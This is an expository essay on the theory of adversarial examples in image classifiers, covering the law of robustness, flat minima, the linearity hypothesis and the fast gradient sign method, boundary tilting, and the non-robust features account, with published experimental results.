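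Under these assumptions, with high probability, every function in the class that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p). This bound omits constants, logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far the training error falls below the noise level.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are random, −1 or 1 with equal probability. A function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, fits the data only if it equals −1 on about half of the inputs and 1 on the rest. But isoperimetry keeps the function near a single value on most inputs, so one of those two outputs has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance of matching all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N functions to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times that, which is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².

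A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, but its output changes smoothly with the weights, so nearby settings compute nearly the same function. Bubeck and Sellke could therefore replace the infinite family with a finite grid of N settings, where log N is roughly p times a logarithm. Solving for L gives √(nd/p).

Making the network smoother in its weights slightly strengthens the conclusion. The Lipschitz constant of the map from weights to functions appears in the bound only inside the logarithm in the denominator. Reducing it a thousandfold typically raises the minimum steepness by about 20 percent, because a smoother family contains fewer distinct functions.

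MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If the inputs are scaled to a typical length of 1, a model with one weight per image needs a Lipschitz constant of about √784 = 28. If the slope stayed that steep, the output would go from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.07, whereas random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart. A million weights lower the bound to 6.9, and it falls to 1 only at 47 million weights, the number of images times the number of pixels per image.

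The data alone do not make this steepness necessary. For inputs spread over a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke describe a gentle function that fits every label by placing a smooth bump on each training point. Specifying this function takes n(d + 1) numbers for n training points in d dimensions, and their theorem shows that no family of functions with far fewer weights can fit the labels as gently. The theorem does not apply if training stops before the model starts to memorise noise.

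Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the robust digit networks trained by Mądry and colleagues, and called the comparison highly speculative. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10 percent to about 90 percent at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95 percent at 3 million. Images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The number of weights their law requires, nd, is then between about 1 and 10 million, which is closer to the observed sizes than the old rule of one weight per example. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they predicted that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion weights, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

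Later work relaxed the assumptions. In general, some limit on the size of the weights is necessary, because a single weight with enough digits could encode many different functions. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that two-layer networks made of rectifiers need no such limit. Creases in different places can't cancel each other, so a gentle function can only have gentle creases, however large the weights. Peter (2026) showed in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that the same bound holds for inputs with fatter tails than isoperimetry allows, as long as the model isn't too large relative to the number of examples.

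The original law has limited implications for adversarial examples because it concerns the steepest slope anywhere in input space, and that slope depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label. If a classifier has about as many weights as training examples and fits noisy labels more closely than any classifier in its family could fit fresh data, this average distance is at most of order 1/√d, where d is the count of numbers in each input. For inputs of 784 numbers with a typical length of 1, that is about 0.04, ignoring constant factors. A large average distance requires roughly nd weights, where n is the number of training examples. Consistent with this, the distance grew as networks became wider in their experiments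 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

All these theorems give a minimum steepness, and real networks can be much steeper. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, and a common network for it has about 36 million weights, so the law of robustness gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of only about 2. An effective dimension below 3,072 would lower this further. Yet with ordinary training, such networks typically have a robust accuracy of zero. Peter also cites a result that one simple type of model, whose first layer is random and never trained, stays non-robust however large it gets. So the law shows that gentle change in the weights does not guarantee gentle change across inputs, but too few weights can't be the main reason why ordinary image classifiers are so easy to fool. Gradient descent's bias towards non-robust solutions may be part of the reason.

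### Do flat minima resist attack?

Ma and Ying's argument predicts that networks in flatter minima should be harder to fool, and researchers have tested this by seeking out flat minima on purpose. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. At each step it finds the small change v in the weights that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that worst point:

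minimise over θ: the largest value of loss(θ + v, x, y) for ‖v‖ ≤ ρ.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that have been perturbed to raise its loss, has the same form with the change in the other argument:

minimise over θ: the largest value of loss(θ, x + r, y) for ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that sharpness-aware minimization made networks more robust than standard training did, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the same benefit, and also that adversarial training gives more robustness but considerably lowers ordinary accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for the worst change in the weights, therefore gives some protection against changes in the input. But standard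 training is a weak baseline, and neither paper treats sharpness-aware minimization as a full replacement for adversarial training.

A closer look at flatness during an attack complicates the picture. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, trained four types of image network on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100. They attacked each network with ten steps of projected gradient descent and measured the flatness of the loss at every step. Their measure, relative sharpness, uses only the weights w of the last layer, and for a single image it equals

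‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ p_j(1 − p_j),

where φ is the list of features that the last layer receives and p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j. A small value means that the loss is flat.

On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps of the attack as the image approached and crossed the border between labels. It then fell almost to zero, although the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the image into a broad, flat region where the network was confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues named the uncanny valley. Adversarially trained networks had these valleys too, but farther from the original images. When the training budget was more than 5/255, a 20-step attack with a budget of 12/255 left the images in sharp regions, and it took 50 steps at 24/255 to find valleys in most of the networks.

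The term p(1 − p) in the formula explains the valley. It is large when the network is undecided and close to zero when it is confident, whether or not it is right. Summed over two classes, it is 0.5 when each has a probability of 0.5, and about 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Low sharpness at an image is therefore partly a sign of confidence, and a network can be very confident about an image that lies close to a border.

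Rescaling the weights can even flatten the loss without moving any decision boundary. If a two-class network's scores differ by 5 at some image, multiplying its last-layer weights by 3 raises the difference to 15. This increases ‖w‖² ninefold but shrinks the sum of p(1 − p) so much that relative sharpness falls by a factor of about 2,400. The network still gives every input the same label, so its adversarial examples are unchanged.

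In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), Walter's group later argued that flatness at an image guarantees a nearly constant loss only within some small distance of that image. In their derivation, flatness in the last layer limits how fast the loss can change as the features φ change, and a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers limits how fast the features can change as the image changes.

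Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, pointed out an error in the first step. A minimum of the average loss need not be a minimum for each example, because the examples' gradients can cancel. Suppose three training examples all have the input x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. A model minimizes the average loss by giving label 1 a probability of 2/3. The gradient of the average loss is then zero, but the gradient for each example is not. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the limit given by the published formula.

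This matters in trained networks too. Opazo took five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 2,048 test images, and pushed each image's features in the direction that raised the loss fastest. Even a push of 0.3 percent of the features' length raised the loss by more than the curvature term allowed, for every image in every network. Opazo also derived a corrected bound that keeps the missing slope term. It held in all the tests, but it concerns changes in the features, so a guarantee about images also requires a bound on how steeply the features respond to the image.

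Walter and colleagues' derivation starts from flatness in the last layer's weights, but it also assumes a bound on how strongly all the earlier layers respond to the input. This is a serious weakness in the whole line of argument. Most of a network lies between the image and the last layer's features, so a proof that assumes this bound has assumed most of what it was supposed to show.

### Steep directions among the weights

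Small changes to the weights can also change a network's output sharply. This is true of any network that can be fooled by a small distortion and whose first layer connects every pixel to every unit through a weight matrix W. If adding r to an image x fools the network, then adding W r xᵀ/‖x‖² to W makes it give the same wrong answer on the unaltered image. This change is at most ‖r‖/‖x‖ times the size of W, or about 18 percent for the digit distortions of norm 1.6.

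The damage-tolerance experiments were unlikely to find such changes because the experimenters did not choose the swaps and deletions to ruin the answer on a particular image. They also averaged the results over many test inputs, which can hide a total failure on one of them. An adversarial example corresponds to a weight change chosen to cause an error, while the swaps and deletions correspond to random noise in the pixels, which networks also mostly tolerate.

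Yu and colleagues found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that removing a single weight out of billions can destroy a language model's ability to write coherent text and reduce its test results to guessing. Setting one weight to zero is a tiny change to the model as a whole, though not to that weight. The weight has to be chosen, because deleting weights at random would almost never hit it.

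Jascha Sohl-Dickstein found another kind of sensitivity in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024). He trained small networks many times with slightly different settings, such as the learning rate, and mapped which runs converged and which diverged. The border between the two was a fractal, with finer detail appearing over many orders of magnitude. Near that border, a tiny change in the settings can determine whether training works. This result is about training rather than finished networks, and developers normally stay well away from the border. But it shows that a process made of small, smooth steps can depend sharply on its initial settings.

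### Broad basins and simple functions

Another reason to expect gentle functions is that training tends to favor simple ones. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. A function that needs only a few of the weights, or that tolerates errors in some of them, takes up more of parameter space than one that needs every weight to be exactly right. Gradient descent is more likely to end up in a large region of low loss, called a broad basin, than in a small one. So to a first approximation, training finds the simplest function that fits the data, and one might expect a simple function not to change abruptly near ordinary photographs.

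The first half of this argument explains why networks with far more weights than training examples usually do well on new examples, even though countless other functions fit the same training data and go wrong everywhere else. It is also a good answer to the crude worry that nobody can predict anything about the function training finds, because so many functions fit.

The weak point in the argument is the inference from simple to gentle. Suppose the training points are at −1 and 1, with labels 0 and 1. Then σ(kx) fits the labels to within 1 percent for every k above about 5, so the basin stretches from about 5 to infinity, and nearly all the functions in it are very steep. These functions are also simple, because they approximate a step at zero, and "Is x above zero?" is about the shortest rule that fits the data.

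Simple classifiers can also have borders close to ordinary images. Von Berg and colleagues mention evidence that gradient descent favours classifiers with few connected decision regions, which they treat as a rough sign that images lie far from the borders. But a linear classifier with two classes has only two regions, and its border can still pass very close to most of the images. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a linear digit classifier, which is about as simple as a classifier can be.

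Their transfer experiment makes the broad-basin argument harder to defend. If adversarial examples came from arbitrary complications that the training data had failed to rule out, two networks trained on different images should have had different ones. Instead, many of the amplified distortions fooled both networks. A shared preference for simple functions would explain why the networks learned similar functions, but those functions had many of the same steep directions.

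## The linearity explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks are easy to fool because they are highly nonlinear. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued nearly the opposite, that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. When an input has many thousands of coordinates, a linear function can respond strongly to a tiny change in one direction but barely to changes of the same size in most others.

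### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight and adds up the results. This sum, w·x, is the score, and the label depends on whether it is above some threshold. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each coordinate then contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight:

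w·(x + ε sign(w)) = w·x + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = w·x + ε‖w‖₁.

If the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by εmd, where d is the number of coordinates. The limit ε applies to each coordinate separately, so an attacker can move the score further in a bigger image without making any one change more visible.

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the terms cancel. The score then typically moves by ε times the Euclidean norm of w, or εm√d when all the weights have the same size. The chosen signs therefore move the score √d times as far as random ones. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so the ratio is about 388. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the chosen signs move the score by 10.5 and random signs by about 0.03. This would explain why the noise in the 2013 experiments had so little effect.

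Goodfellow and colleagues point out that image files typically store each brightness in 8 bits and discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A sensible classifier should ignore changes below that precision, but a linear classifier can't because it adds up its responses to all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", a message hidden in a picture by chance. The classifier responds only to the pattern that matches its weights, however faint that pattern is compared with the rest of the image.

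### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers have made them nearly so in order to train them. Rectifiers consist of straight pieces, and so do maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions. Older networks used S-shaped units, and people tuned them carefully to stay on the nearly straight middle part of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for linear classifiers should therefore work on deep networks too, with the gradient of the loss in place of w:

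x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient computation per image, whereas the 2013 attack solved an optimization problem for each one. On a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method is the strongest possible attack for a given limit on the change to each pixel. It lowered the accuracy of one such classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, from 98.4 percent to 1 percent.

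| Classifier | ε | Errors under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, ten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network, ten digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A change of 0.25 to a digit's pixels is visible, but people can still read the digit easily because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. On GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image file, was enough to change the label of an example image.

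The success of such a crude attack supports the theory. If the gradient changed direction sharply within a distance of ε, a single straight step would usually fail to change the label. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the ten class scores for one digit as ε varied. The scores followed straight lines with occasional bends, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in tiny isolated pockets, a slightly larger ε would have restored the right label.

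The last row of the table, by contrast, is for a network of radial basis function units, which are far from linear because each responds only to inputs near a stored prototype. The network still got most of the attacked digits wrong, but its confidence in those answers was 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on ordinary digits. Such units generalize poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with enough of this nonlinearity to resist attack, they could not fit even the training data well using gradient descent.

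Random noise could not replace attacks in training either. A maxout network trained with random changes of 0.25 to every pixel still misclassified 86.2 percent of the attacked digits. A random change is almost perpendicular to the steep direction, so a network trained on it learns very little about that direction.

### Why the same example fools several networks

On a linear function, any change that points partly along the gradient will work as an attack if it is large enough, so the attacker doesn't have to find an exact point. A distortion made for one network should therefore fool another with a roughly similar gradient if the attacker enlarges it. This fits the 2013 transfer experiment, in which distortions rarely fooled a network trained on different images until the experimenters amplified them.

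Networks also tend to give the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and that this classifier changes little with the sample used to train it. They tested the idea on digits altered to fool a deep maxout network. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. For the radial basis function network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3 percent.

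The difference supports the hypothesis, but 54.3 percent is still high, since picking among the nine wrong labels at random would give about 11 percent. Some digits look alike, which probably accounts for part of the agreement. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest instead that the radial basis function network behaves partly like a linear one. They accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

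If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should cancel those quirks out. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this with an ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1 percent of adversarial examples designed against all twelve networks and 87.9 percent of those designed against just one.

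### Growth with the square root of the dimension

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that m shrinks as the number of coordinates d grows, so the damage εmd grows more slowly than d. Before training, programmers set the weights at random, and they make them smaller when a unit has more inputs so that its output stays about the same size. This requires weights of about 1/√d, which makes the damage proportional to εd/√d, or ε√d.

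A single unit with d = 150,528 inputs of size about 1, and weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, typically has an output of about 1. The absolute values of its weights add up to about 310, so an attacker who changes each input by ε = 0.007 can move the output by about 2.2, which is usually enough to change its sign. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move the output by about 0.007.

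Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for networks of rectifiers, whether fully connected or convolutional. They assumed that the weights are independent, with mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, and that each rectifier blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. To a first approximation, an attack that changes each pixel by at most ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. In these networks that sum grows in proportion to √d, regardless of the number or arrangement of layers. Adding layers creates more paths from a pixel to the output, but the standard weight sizes compensate exactly. The theorem does not cover networks with skip connections.

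Training destroys the independence of the weights, so the researchers also ran experiments. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, then trained networks with the same number of weights on each size. The networks were equally accurate at every size, but both the sum of the gradient's absolute values and the networks' vulnerability still grew with √d. Strong adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it. During training, the gradients shrank at the training images but grew at the test images. A network may therefore remain roughly as steep away from its training images as it was at its random starting point.

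### One step on a random network

A steep slope at an image doesn't guarantee that the label flips nearby, because the slope could level off first. Several theorems rule this out for networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first, for networks whose layers narrow rapidly. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues) removed that condition for two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri) extended the result to deeper networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) to convolutional networks.

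In all four papers the network outputs one number, whose sign is the label. For rectifier networks, the results hold with high probability for any fixed input x other than zero. For smooth units, Bubeck and colleagues require the norm of x to be of order √d, and Daniely and Mehalel require every input value to lie between −1 and 1. The distances below are Euclidean and omit constants.

| Theorem | Random networks covered | Attack that flips the sign | Distance from x |
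|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Rectifiers, fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the one before | Following the gradient in very small steps | ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, rectifiers or smooth units, width less than exponential in d | One gradient step | ‖x‖/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Rectifiers, fixed depth, no layer vastly wider than another | One gradient step | ‖x‖/√d, with a constant that grows with depth |
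| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units, fixed depth, layers that don't widen much | One gradient step, with probability at least 0.95 | ‖x‖/√d, if most input values are well away from zero |

For a 224 by 224 color image, ‖x‖/√d is about 0.25% of the image's norm. Daniely and Mehalel note that this is essentially the smallest distance possible, because even a random linear function requires a change of that order.

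The proof by Bubeck and colleagues shows why one gradient step is enough to change the sign of a random network's output. When the input is scaled to have norm √d, the output and its gradient are both of order 1. For smooth units the second derivative is at most of order 1/√d, so a step of length R changes the gradient by only about R/√d. With d = 150,528 and R = 5, that is around 1 percent. The function is therefore nearly linear over this distance, and a step of a few units down the gradient takes the output past zero. Rectifiers have no second derivative at their kinks, but a short step switches so few of them on or off that the overall gradient hardly changes.

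Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming Goodfellow's hypothesis, and that seems right for random networks. But not every network with random weights is fragile. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random network can be so deep that its output is nearly constant, so changing the input rarely changes the classification.

### What random weights leave out

A random network has learned nothing, so nothing keeps its output away from zero. For rectifier networks without added constants, the output is exactly ∇f(x)·x. If the gradient stays the same along the way, the distance to a flip is therefore

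|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos φ|,

where φ is the angle between the image and the gradient. In a random network the two are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√d. Training could change this by turning the gradient towards patterns that are really in the images. With a cosine of 0.1, for example, an attacker would need to change the image by a tenth of its norm. The theorems don't settle how far training goes in this direction.

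Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on trained networks of two to eight layers that classified digits as odd or even. They scaled the images to a norm of 28, so ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of the 1,000 digits they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. In this case, training had not moved the boundary far from where a random network would have it.

Some steep directions may persist because training never changes the weights along them. For a training example x, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's weights is g xᵀ, so the example changes those weights only along x. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the random starting weights unchanged in any direction perpendicular to every training image. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) proves that trained two-layer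 networks have large gradients in such directions when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, make these networks more robust.

Randomness left over from initialization can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, though. Two networks that start from independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a distortion aimed at one should hardly affect the other. They must fail together because of something they share, such as the data. Goodfellow's reference classifier is one proposal for what they share.

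### Steep without being jagged

If the linear account is right, adversarial examples are evidence that learned functions are steep near ordinary images, and so not smooth in one of the three senses set out at the start, but not that they are jagged. In the example with weights of 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.007 moves the score by 10.5. Halving the pixel change halves the effect, and the score passes through every value in between. This resembles Kulveit's steep but continuous cliff, except that here the whole change in score results from a change to the image too small to see.

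The argument for graceful failure depends on the slope being gentle in every direction, but linearity in a high-dimensional space makes the worst direction hundreds of times steeper than a typical one. The same network can therefore lose accuracy gradually under random noise but fail abruptly under adversarial perturbations.

If the linear account is right, one of the optimists' premises also counts against their view. Engineers choose nearly linear units because gradient descent works well when the gradient at one point is a good guide to what happens a short distance away. An attacker needs the same property from the input gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that models that are easy to optimize are also easy to perturb.

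### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the dimension argument. The attack's effect w·η and the score w·x both grow with the number of pixels, and if they grow at the same rate, a larger image is no easier to attack. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and at 200 by 200, which has over 50 times as many pixels. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 percent, and fooling them on 99 percent of the test digits took about the same change per pixel, roughly 0.16.

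They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the pixels on the right equally. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half gray, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes.

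Both examples are sound, and they show that linearity and high dimension aren't sufficient. Vulnerability also depends on how well the weights match the images. Suppose all weights have size m and all pixel values have size 1. If the signs of the weights match those of the pixels, the score is md, and the attacker must change each pixel by 1 to cancel it. If the signs are unrelated, the score is only about m√d, and a change of 1/√d is enough. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers were closer to the first case, since they had learned smooth weights that resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Random networks are an example of the second.

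Their own explanation, boundary tilting, describes how a trained classifier can end up with badly matched weights. Suppose that every data point has a first coordinate of 1 or −1, depending on its class, and a second coordinate of 0. The score x₁ separates the classes perfectly, and each point is 1 unit from the boundary. The score x₁ + 10x₂ labels every data point the same way x₁ does, so no test on ordinary data could distinguish the two classifiers. But its boundary is tilted so far that each point is only about 0.1 units from it.

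Real data vary at least a little in most directions, but this barely limits how far the decision boundary can tilt. Tanay and Griffin consider normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a million times smaller than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2 percent of the data, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

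Classifiers tilt in this way when they overfit. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5 percent of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise and trained two linear classifiers on the new set. One had a penalty that discouraged it from fitting every example, and its weights stayed within about 3 degrees of the line joining the average images of the two classes. The other fitted all the noise images too, and its weights were 87 degrees from that line. Its adversarial examples had faint, meaningless speckle, like those of deep networks. On the real 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty also increased the angle, from about 4 to 83 degrees.

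They suggest that adversarial examples in deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting, through some nonlinear version of tilting. This is harder to accept, because networks that overfit different training images should tilt in different directions, yet distortions transfer between them. They also found that an ordinary penalty on large weights stops working if the data are rescaled first, and they did not know how to penalize tilting in a deep network. But their geometric point is still correct, and it is consistent with the earlier point about steepness. A tilted boundary is flat but lies too close to the data, because the score is steep in a direction in which the data vary little.

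### How straight ordinary networks are

A different objection is that real networks aren't linear enough for the theory. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this with an algorithm that finds every boundary between a rectifier network's linear pieces along a line between two inputs. They found many pieces between an image and its fast gradient sign version, usually more than in a random direction. They acknowledge that the theory requires only a roughly constant gradient, not a single linear piece, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250 percent.

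This is serious evidence against a literal reading of Goodfellow's claim. It matters less for the attack itself, which depends only on the gradient's component along its path, so the rest of the gradient can change a great deal without affecting whether the step works.

Comparing one-step attacks with longer ones tests the linear explanation more directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 4/255. A single step left 38.0 percent of images correctly classified, and 20 steps of projected gradient descent left 0.2 percent. The linear approximation at the original image is therefore enough to fool the network on most images, but the attacker has to recompute the gradient along the way to fool it on nearly all the rest.

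### Why robust networks look more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that networks trained to resist attack became more linear, though they should become less linear if linearity caused their vulnerability. After some extra training on adversarial examples, the loss curved much less around the test images. A single-step attack then did nearly as much damage as a 20-step attack, with 61.0 percent of images still classified correctly after the single step and 56.9 percent after the 20 steps. The researchers conclude that linearity near the data is good for robustness.

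Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the same effect with a quantity γ, the largest error that a straight-line prediction of the loss makes anywhere within the budget. When they trained networks against weak attacks of one or two steps, γ was around 10. With four or more steps it fell to around 0.1. They also proved that for any change δ within the budget,

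|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ₓ loss(x)| + γ.

The first term on the right is the contribution of the slope, and γ is the contribution of bending. Both must be small for a network to be robust. A straight function is still vulnerable if its slope is steep, so ordinary networks could fail mainly because their slopes are steep, even if robust networks are straighter.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a formula that allows a comparison of the two. If the loss must rise by c to change the label, the slope is g and the largest curvature is ν, then the smallest successful change is at least

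(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1),

as long as a quadratic curve describes the loss well. With c = 1, g = 1 and almost no curvature, this distance is 1. Raising the curvature to 4 halves it. Raising the slope to 10 instead reduces it to 0.1.

Part of the apparent conflict also comes from measuring the linearity of the loss rather than of the scores. For an exactly linear classifier with two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score in favor of the correct class. If an attack lowers z from 5 to −5, the loss rises from 0.007 to about 5, but a linear prediction from the starting point gives 0.07, so the error γ is at least 4.9. If smaller weights let the attack lower z only from 5 to 4, the error is about 0.005. By this measure, the more robust classifier with smaller weights looks a thousand times more linear, though the scores of both are exactly linear.

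That can't be the full explanation, because ordinary networks are themselves less linear near their data than robustly trained ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted linear pieces, a measure that doesn't involve the loss, and found up to five times fewer in robustly trained networks along the same lines through input space. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a similar gap under random perturbations, which seldom push an image across a decision boundary. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the average departure from linearity was about 400 times smaller after adversarial training.

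Reducing curvature also improves robustness. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network with a curvature penalty and no adversarial examples, its accuracy under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255 rose from 0.0 to 36.3 percent. Adversarial training reached 43.7 percent.

The penalty reduces both curvature and slope, so this result does not by itself show that curvature matters more. The loss can never be negative, and it is close to zero on a well-learned image. If it rose steeply in one direction and were nearly linear, it would have to fall below zero in the opposite direction. The loss can therefore be nearly linear near such an image only if it is also nearly flat.

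## The non-robust features explanation

The linear account explains how many tiny changes add up to a large one, but not why separately trained networks are steep in the same directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these directions come from the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people can't see, and networks learn them because using them lowers the loss. An attacker who reverses such a pattern changes the network's answer without changing anything a person would notice.

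### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful for some positive ρ if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over labeled images. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means that the feature predicts the label well. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if the average stays at least γ after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

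E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A non-robust feature is useful, but the worst changes push its average below zero, so that it points to the wrong class.

The simplest features measure how far an image lies along one direction in input space. If the images have a standard deviation of s along that direction, scaling the feature to a variance of 1 means dividing by s. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε can then shift the feature by ε/s, which reduces its usefulness from ρ to a robust usefulness of ρ − ε/s. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, this is 0.45 when s is 5, but −2 when s is 0.1. A feature is fragile if images vary little along its direction, however well it predicts the label. Tanay and Griffin also attributed adversarial examples to directions of low variance, but they thought classifiers came to depend on them by overfitting, whereas Ilyas and colleagues think these directions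 carry real information.

### Rebuilding the training images

Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to remove non-robust features from photographs, since nobody can delete a feature directly. They first trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, so that it relied mostly on robust features. For each training image x, they then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, until it produced activations similar to those of x in the robust network's last layer of features. They gave the resulting image x's label. Because the starting image was chosen at random, any pattern that the robust network did not rely on should be unrelated to the new label.

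They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.25 or 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, the larger distance changes each number by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

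| Training images | Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy at 0.25 | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49 to 48.20 percent. Gradient descent and the network design stayed the same, so this is evidence against explaining adversarial vulnerability by either of them alone.

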